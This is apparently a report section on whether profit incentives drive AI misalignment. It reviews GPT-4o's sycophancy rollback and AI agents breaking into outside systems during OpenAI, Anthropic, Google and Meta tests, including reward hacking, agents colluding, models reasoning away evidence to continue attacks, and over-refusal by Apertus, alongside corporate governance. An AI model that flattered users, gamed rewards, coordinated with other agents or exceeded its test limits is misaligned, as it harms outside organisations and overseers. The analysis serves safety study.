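El and Zou conclude that market pressure erodes alignment, but the election task involved no profit. Disinformation rose by about a quarter on average when the reward was votes, much as misrepresentation rose by 29 percent when the reward was sales. Both tasks used the same method, and no money changed hands in either. In both, the reward depended on pleasing an audience that couldn't check the facts. A charity that trained a model to bring in donations would presumably have the same problem.

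The experiment provides less evidence about rivalry than its title suggests. The same model wrote both messages, each without seeing the other, so it never had a competitor to respond to. El and Zou used contests to score messages, and they might have found the same faults if the audience had rated each message out of ten.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more eager to please, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

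The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

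Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later described that decision as the wrong call. The preference for agreeable answers that had distorted the training also made the trial look like a success.

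OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

This episode is the best real example of the modest version of claim (b). OpenAI, whose income depends on people liking its product, rewarded the product for being liked, then overruled its own experts because users were happy. But the reward was approval, not revenue, and a nonprofit that wanted a helpful chatbot might collect the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's own nonprofit still controlled the company at the time. The episode doesn't show whether the people who approved the launch were thinking about income, users' wishes or both.

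### Models built without shareholders

The closest comparison would be a set of safety tests on equally capable models from companies, charities and governments, but no such set exists. There are few tests of noncommercial models, and these models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the newest version of Switzerland's public model, reports that the model's larger version scores 32 percent on a set of very hard four-choice science questions, where guessing would earn 25. A version of OLMo scores 35 percent and Google's Gemma 4 scores 72 percent, though Gemma 4 is less than half the size of Apertus and far from Google's strongest model.

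The same report contains one useful comparison, of how often models respond safely to dangerous requests that come with pictures. The larger Apertus model did so 71.5 percent of the time and Ai2's Molmo2 74.9 percent. Among the commercial models, the rate ranged from 42.1 percent for Pixtral, made by the French company Mistral, to 82.0 percent for a Google model. Ownership doesn't separate the safe models from the unsafe ones in this test. But the test only covers misuse, and a model that refuses every dangerous request could still cheat on its tasks or deceive its developers.

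Noncommercial developers have mostly borrowed the industry's tests. Ai2 chose four of its safety tests because other developers commonly use them, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The evidence on behaviour closer to loss of control comes mainly from Paulo and Golechha and their colleagues, who made OLMo misbehave by training it further. OLMo did worse than GPT-OSS in several of Golechha's tests, but this is not a fair comparison of a nonprofit with a company, because the researchers started from early versions of OLMo that hadn't finished Ai2's training, whereas OpenAI had already finished training GPT-OSS.

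According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Swiss built Apertus to give Switzerland control over its own AI and to let others reuse the parts. Its developers wrote a charter of values and trained the smaller version to follow it. That version's score for following the charter rose from 33 to 67 over the later stages of training. Companies would be unlikely to choose that goal, so public ownership changed what the developers rewarded.

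However, the developers trained Apertus with familiar methods. They fine-tuned it on examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on the answers that an AI judge preferred. For programming tasks they rewarded only code that passed every test, the kind of reward that models exploited in the cheating experiments. Commercial models from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and other companies wrote many of the examples, and an Alibaba model judged whether answers followed the Swiss charter. Khalifa and Khan's 1 percent result suggests that a public model may pick up bad behaviour from a company's model that it learns from.

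Apertus also developed unintended faults. As its developers trained it to be safer and more helpful, it began to refuse many more harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. One training method made the larger version's answers short and brittle, so the developers added another stage to repair them. These problems are mild, but they arose from the same gap between what training scored and what the developers intended, in a project with no shareholders and no product to defend.

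### What depends on the reward and what on the method

Apertus's faults and the experiments without a commercial reward are enough to reject the stronger version of claim (b), that profit is the source of misalignment. The modest version still holds, because flattery and misleading sales pitches depend heavily on what the developer chooses to reward. A developer that needs income has a reason to reward approval and sales, but a different owner could stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

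A different owner could not so easily drop the reward for passing tests, because a model that can't write working code is of little use to anyone. Cheating could spread into sabotage or deceit because of how models generalise, or carry what they learn in one situation into others. This risk matters more for loss of control than flattery does, and it may help explain why AI agents have broken into outside systems during tests. An owner with more time could check the tests more carefully and add more safety training. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. More time would therefore reduce the danger, but researchers would still have a poor understanding of how models generalise.

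The two sources of failure might also combine. El and Zou checked only the pitches, statements and posts that the models had learned to write. If a model that learns to mislead customers also becomes malicious in general, as models trained on bad advice do, then a commercial reward could cause much more than misleading advertising. Researchers could easily test this by asking the models trained on sales and those trained on votes the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used. If both kinds gave malicious answers, the problem would lie in rewarding persuasion. If only the sales models did, supporters of the profit diagnosis would have their first clear evidence that a commercial goal can corrupt a model's behaviour well beyond selling.

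## Loss-of-control incidents across companies with different structures

In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The four companies have different legal forms, so comparing their incidents is a rough way to check whether legal form makes a difference.

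### OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI found that the agents tended to cheat, persist with tasks that looked impossible, exchange messages when they should have worked alone, and adopt one another's goals.

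The cheating resembles the reward hacking researchers have produced in experiments. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the tools had become more common, and that training had then reinforced them. Some of the test's tasks may also have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

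The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. A company gains nothing from behaviour like this. One agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part.

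OpenAI also describes failures by its own staff. It ran the test without the protections it gives its customers' models. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT made a model less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant, and testing resumed.

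OpenAI already had the tools, so these omissions are hard to blame on the state of the science. It removed some protections to measure what the models could do, and a nonprofit laboratory might have done the same. But that does not explain the missing monitor, which could have watched the test without weakening the model. OpenAI is now using significantly more computing power for monitoring, so cost or priorities may have played a part.

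METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period leaves out the warning in May and the days when OpenAI discovered what had happened. Evidence about the company's priorities would probably come from those times.

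### California's explanation

Bonta is suing OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls it. He accuses them of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, when he accepted OpenAI's restructuring, he said the concessions he had won ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

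The California Attorney General now calls the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture of growth, while also calling its models unpredictable. Both can be true, because a company can foresee that poorly protected tests will end badly without knowing what a model will do. On this reading, OpenAI was negligent because it knew the models were unreliable and tested them without enough protection.

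The state's case depends partly on the technical diagnosis, because a weak testing environment would have mattered much less if OpenAI had known how to make its models stay within their task. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, but he describes the models as deceptive and destructive, much as people who worry about misalignment do.

His evidence for the culture of growth is mainly alleged carelessness. He says OpenAI broke its own policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If managers ignored a warning to save time, that would support the profit or race diagnosis, but if they missed it because one team didn't tell another, they may just have been disorganised, as any large institution can be. Internal messages could settle this at a trial. They might also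 show whether managers who hurried were thinking about revenue or about rivals, since "growth and rapid model development" covers both.

Bonta and OpenAI also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days after the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI then notified the company. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16, so OpenAI was late in either account.

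According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event. But it doesn't show how often tests led to a loss of control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

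OpenAI disputes that picture. In a statement that Smalley quotes, a spokesperson described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the misaligned activity, citing the technical report, the outside review, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also argues that every major lab has found the same problem. That claim is easier to assess, because three of its competitors have described their own incidents.

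### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, describes three break-ins that the company found by reviewing its test records. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. In every case, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

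In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

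Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

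The company concluded that Claude had shown two kinds of misalignment, interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue and pursuing its task recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent figure may not apply to real systems.

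Anthropic then searched the model's training for a single cause and could not find one. Biased reasoning appeared in the reinforcement learning records but did not become more common during training, so the tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. More alignment training reduced it. These results support the technical diagnosis, since Anthropic had full access to the model and its training and still couldn't say where the behaviour came from. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which is Khlaaf's point about basic engineering.

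A fifth case involved no such error. The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took several unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute has no shareholders or product to launch. Its test shows that a public body can also have a loss-of-control incident, although a company built the model.

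### Google and Meta point to the test

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. It guessed passwords at one and found exposed login details at the other two. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model had mistaken the companies for permitted targets and stopped once it determined they were real. Google also said this was not misalignment. Irregular, which ran the test, said human error had given its fictional company a name that overlapped with a real internet domain.

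Meta said in August that its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026).

Google's incident looks much like the one with Claude Opus 4.7, in which a real company also shared its name with a fictional target. Anthropic called its model reckless, while Google found no misalignment. The incidents do differ, because Gemini stopped when it realised its mistake, while Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and went ahead, assuming it was part of the exercise. But Google's explanation is close to the one Anthropic gave in July and dropped after closer study. A company's finding on cause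 depends on how hard it looks, and it is more comfortable to stop at a tester's mistake than to conclude that its own model is reckless.

### Incidents by legal form

| Company | Legal form | What its models did | The company's finding on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation that a charity controls | Attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Misalignment, missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings |
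| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Misalignment, in tests with an unintended internet connection |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Entered three companies' systems | A mistake about which targets it could attack, not misalignment |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | An error by the testing partner |

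Incidents occurred under every legal form in the table, including at companies with a controlling charity or a trust. This is evidence that changing a company's structure alone is not enough to keep its models within bounds.

The table can't support much more than that, partly because the incidents aren't independent. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular said that the same security issues were behind Google's incident and similar ones at other labs. A person familiar with the matter said that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Much of the table may therefore describe one contractor's mistakes, repeated with several customers' models. The Hugging Face attack is an exception because it began in OpenAI's own research environment. It is also the worst incident in the table, and it happened at the one company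 under a charity's control, but one event isn't enough to draw a conclusion about charities.

The companies also differ in how much they tell the public. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and gave METR wide access, including to records from outside the incident period. Google confirmed its break-ins only on September 18, the day The Wall Street Journal reported them, although Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, as KQED notes, but those reports don't necessarily let outsiders compare companies. A firm that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

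A company also has more chances to lose control of a model if it runs more hacking tests, with stronger models and longer tasks. Anthropic first checked about 141,000 test records, then widened the search to roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no further incidents as severe as its four. Comparing those four with OpenAI's 80 doesn't show that Anthropic is 20 times safer, because the two companies were counting different things.

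The comparison also lacks a frontier developer without commercial pressure, the case that matters most for judging whether profit incentives are to blame. All four companies sell products and compete, so even a complete and accurate record of their incidents couldn't show how such a developer would behave.

### Lévesque's comparison of structures and conduct

Lévesque asks whether the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affect what the companies do. OpenAI's changes of structure also allow a comparison within one company over time. Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

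The argument is that AI companies need to keep raising money to build ever more expensive AI. Investors have funded them at enormous valuations, even though the companies often struggle to make a profit. Lévesque writes that under this pressure it is "unclear whether any of them have the right incentives" to put a mission to benefit humanity first when doing so would hurt their finances.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but "unclear" incentives do not show that companies always put money first. Evidence for that would have to come from decisions in which safety or the public interest clearly conflicted with income. Such decisions are hard to identify from outside, because a company may hurry out of fear that it will run out of money or that a rival will get there first, and both fears lead to the same release date. Lévesque's wording also makes the claim easy to contradict, since a single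 decision to give up income for safety would be an exception to "any tensions".

Anthropic's finances partly support the argument about cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. With that much cash, it hardly needs to ship a product next month to survive. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash, and it will need customers or investors to pay for the rest. Anthropic chose to make those commitments, so the pressure they create comes partly from its decision to stay at the frontier.

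### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how far a company can go in shielding its managers from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides control in this way:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The filing describes its trustees as financially disinterested.
- A company belonging to the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
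- Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9 percent between them.
- Employees other than the founders will receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters.

The founders' special share pays them nothing, but it lets each founder keep a say over the controlling votes even after giving away 98 percent of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date. Amazon and Google, which are strategic partners as well as investors, hold shares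 that normally carry no vote.

Founder control is common at technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. A trust that picks most of the board is much rarer, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physics professor.

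New investors will have almost no power to vote out cautious managers, so this structure would remove most of the danger if profit endangered the public mainly through such votes. Yet by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells these investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This fits the race diagnosis better than one that blames investors' greed, because a founder with 50.1 percent of the votes can ignore an angry shareholder but still has to worry about OpenAI. However, the founders also own shares and would lose money if a rival won.

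The founders' special share doesn't exist until just before the sale, so the incidents earlier in 2026 don't show whether it works. The trust already existed but did not prevent them.

### Why OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI, which Bonta accuses of putting growth first, paused reinforcement learning in August 2026 on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. The company wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to KQED, OpenAI had also paused a different unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub.

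By then OpenAI was slowly restarting some of its other research under stricter rules. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use software tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The largest run was to wait until smaller trials had produced more evidence that the models were aligned.

These pauses are some evidence against the claim that financial interest settles every conflict, since delay is expensive for a company that needs to sell its next model, but they don't disprove it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to reassure customers, officials and the other companies whose systems its agents had entered. Another attack could have cost far more than a few weeks' work, so a manager who cared only about money might have made the same decision in August.

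The continued hold on the largest run is slightly better evidence of caution, because OpenAI kept it in place while letting other work resume, though the company was under wide scrutiny at the time. Both pauses followed an incident, so they show that OpenAI will stop after something has gone wrong, which won't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. A pause prompted by a forecast of danger would be more reassuring. OpenAI did cite both the attack and the expected capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

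The pauses also show that a company can stop alone for a short time. This is consistent with the race models, in which a lab loses little of its position by pausing for a few weeks but could lose the race by pausing for a year. Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone concerns longer delays. OpenAI has not tried a long delay alone either, and doing so would be a much harder test of its charity's control over the company.

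## The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its charity's control over the company. Former employees, law professors, nonprofit groups and Elon Musk tried to stop the plan, and two state attorneys general had the authority to block it. The dispute is a useful test case for the claim that profit incentives cause catastrophic AI risk, because the two sides argued over who should direct an AI developer and said little about how it trains its models.

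### From the first plan to the final deal

At the time, the charity ran all of OpenAI through a capped-profit company. OpenAI (2024) wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would own some of the shares and hire staff to work on health care, education and science. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI argued that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares.

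Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, saw "red flags" in the restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded but separate charity would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company".

OpenAI changed the plan on May 5, 2025. The charity would keep control and become a large shareholder, but the caps on investors' profits would be removed. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the number of rivals as a reason for removing them. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

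People who knew the company disagreed about how much had changed. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The Japanese investor SoftBank had recently put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed" since December, Lovely (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Both could be right if SoftBank mainly wanted ordinary shares and Taylor meant who appoints the directors.

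OpenAI completed the deal on October 28, 2025. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Taylor announced that the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on technical ways to reduce AI's risks.

### The six safeguards

The campaign's main text is Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter sent that April to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and ten former OpenAI employees. They wrote to these two officials because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they are meant to serve, which given OpenAI's mission means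 everyone.

The signatories listed six safeguards that the December plan would remove or put in doubt. The table shows what happened to each one in the final deal, based on the comparison in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025).

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | Final deal | Subject of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Lost | Kept for safety and security decisions only | Greed, and a legal duty to restrain it |
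| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to that purpose | Lost | Kept for the charity's remaining powers and the agreed terms | Legal duty |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly lost | Lost | Greed |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Kept | Greed, in the form of conflicts of interest |
| The charity governs any AGI | Lost by default | Lost | Greed and power |
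| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Uncertain | Kept as a published principle | Racing, and the danger of haste |

None of the six is about how to train or test a model. The profit caps have the weakest connection to catastrophe, since they determine who gets the money if AGI is enormously valuable, and there would be no profits to share if an AI killed everyone. A cap might still slow a race by making victory worth less, much as a promise to donate windfall profits does in Bova and colleagues' model.

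Control over AGI is more closely connected to catastrophic risk. Under the old structure, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had no rights to AGI technology, so the charity could have decided not to sell an AGI, or handed it to a public body. The final deal removed that exclusion. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though the group accepted that the old rule would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

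The promise to stop and help a rival comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI gave the race diagnosis there, writing that it feared "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise has a loophole, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. The signatories asked whether OpenAI considered the other leading labs unfit, and if so why.

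### Why a shareholder's control is weaker

Newspapers reported the change of plan in May 2025 as a retreat. In a follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained why the charity might keep control in name and still lose most of it:

1. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally only have to balance the two.
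2. A director whom the charity appoints has the same duty to balance as one whom investors appoint.
3. If the charity fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.
4. The attorneys general supervise the charity, not the corporation, so they can't make the charity use powers it no longer has.

Only large shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and the group knew of no reported case of this in the decade since the law passed. It asked the attorneys general to require a primary duty to the mission in the corporation's founding certificate. It also wanted either stronger powers for the charity or some other way to enforce that duty.

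This is an argument about legal duty from beginning to end. It would be just as sound if OpenAI made cars.

### Safe, or less unsafe

The campaigners objected that OpenAI had promised a higher standard, benefited from the promise, and now wanted to drop it under the kind of pressure it was meant to resist. They did not claim that a charity would make AI safe, and they wrote in a footnote to the April letter that they do not think it "impossible in principle for a commercial enterprise to build AGI responsibly".

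They also wrote that blocking the plan would not be enough, because the existing safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". They wanted a board with technical expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from managers. This suggests they did not think charitable status was sufficient.

The April letter lists OpenAI's failings to rebut the idea that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its competitors. Among other things, the campaigners accused the company of rushing safety tests to meet a launch date and breaking a promise to give a safety team 20 percent of its computing power. All of this happened while the charity controlled the company. The list is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's managers, but it also weakens the case that the charity's control was protecting the public.

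The letter mentions the technology's danger mainly as a reason why control matters. It quotes OpenAI's own warning that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, but doesn't suggest that profit would cause the misalignment. It also describes an imaginary nonprofit that exists to keep nuclear technology safe and sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. The comparison works well as an argument about duty, but it fits poorly with blaming profit, since the real project belonged to a government and had no shareholders.

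In November, Not for Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had in most respects "retained the ability to ensure AGI is built safely", but had lost some of the safeguards that kept it to its mission. Anyone who holds the technical diagnosis would deny that OpenAI ever had that ability. The campaigners, though, were writing to attorneys general, who enforce charity law and cannot order a company to solve an open research problem.

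### OpenAI's defence

A separate coalition of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Ten days after changing its plan, OpenAI sent him a 13-page legal defence in response.

Most of OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is about money. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Donations could not pay for this, so OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019. By 2025, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in a year and Google $75 billion, and Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure and others had made their funding conditional on changing it.

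Defenders of the restructuring argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with "for-profit companies that lack a charitable mission". This defence relies on the profit diagnosis as much as the campaign does, because both sides thought it would be dangerous to leave AGI to companies that answer only to investors. OpenAI concluded that it had to raise more money to beat those companies, and its critics replied that doing so would turn it into one.

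The defence could also encourage a race, because it treats a rival's victory as a danger in itself, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If nobody knows how to align an AGI, a well-meaning developer that raises hundreds of billions of dollars to build one first only adds another competitor.

Not for Private Gain had already answered some of this in April. The group accepted that competitiveness might be relevant but pointed out that OpenAI's purpose is not to win market share. It argued that if the fear was that China would develop advanced AI first, OpenAI could give its computers, staff and research to another American lab or to the government. It also noted that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its shares required ending the charity's control.

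Events supported the campaigners on that last point. After OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", PYMNTS reported. Raising capital may have justified issuing ordinary shares, but it evidently didn't require the whole December plan.

OpenAI's lawyers also tied the criticism to Musk, whom they named nearly twenty times by Lovely's count. They suggested that the petition echoed competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition behind the petition, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying the coalition's members worked with Musk. Not for Private Gain told Lovely that it had no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one. The lawyers also accused Aguilar's coalition of wrongly claiming that OpenAI meant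 to end the charity's control over its core work. Lovely points out that this was OpenAI's public plan when the coalition wrote.

OpenAI's lawyers argued more convincingly that nobody had diverted the charity's main assets, its financial stakes in the company, to private use. Their comparison with Mozilla, a foundation that has long owned the company behind the Firefox browser, shows only that a charity can lawfully control a business, which the campaigners had never disputed.

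### What California and Delaware obtained

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the final deal in return for commitments. The California Department of Justice (2025) put its terms in a memorandum dated October 27, and five of the clauses deal directly with safety.

| Clause | What OpenAI must do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying |
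| 9 | The charity's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, with a right to approve the corporation's actions on safety | The exact scope, which depends on a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the charity's board, may attend all the corporation's board meetings, and receives the safety information its directors get | Whether the other members are independent of the corporation |
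| 11 | The committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | How dangerous a model must be before the committee has to act |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Which measures |

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under Clause 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, so the agreement preserved an existing power. Preserving it still mattered, because the December plan would have left the charity with no say over the company's operations beyond its votes as a minority shareholder.

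The memorandum doesn't specify what tests a model must pass, how OpenAI should isolate a model during testing, or how much computing power should go to safety research. The committee could demand these things but isn't required to. The only drastic step clause 11 names is halting a release, but most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model OpenAI never meant to release. Clause 9 extends the committee's oversight to development, so the committee could presumably have intervened there too.

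Other clauses help outsiders monitor OpenAI. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the charity's board twice a year. His office gets 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control or of mission, and can hire experts at the charity's expense to review the change. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the corporation's board decides who counts as independent. Clause 4 requires the corporation to publish the Charter. According to Not for Private Gain, the Charter's promise to help a rival would be legally binding only if it were in the corporation's founding certificate, and OpenAI did not put it there.

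Delaware obtained very similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that at least two of the charity's directors must be off the corporation's board within a year. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only charity director who was not on both boards. The others were supposed to supervise themselves, with annual training on how to keep their two sets of duties separate. Not for Private Gain wrote that the charity's power to hire and fire these directors is "effectively meaningless" if they are loyal mainly to the corporation. Other shareholders can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

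The charity also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It owns 26 percent of the shares, and it will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the prospect of extra shares could make the committee favour speed. The existing shares may matter more. If halting a release cut the company's value by 5 percent, for example, the charity would lose about $6.5 billion. The old structure had a similar weakness, because it entitled the charity to all profits above the caps. Putting a charity in charge of a company doesn't remove the profit incentive if the charity's budget depends on the company's success.

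### Slogans and headlines

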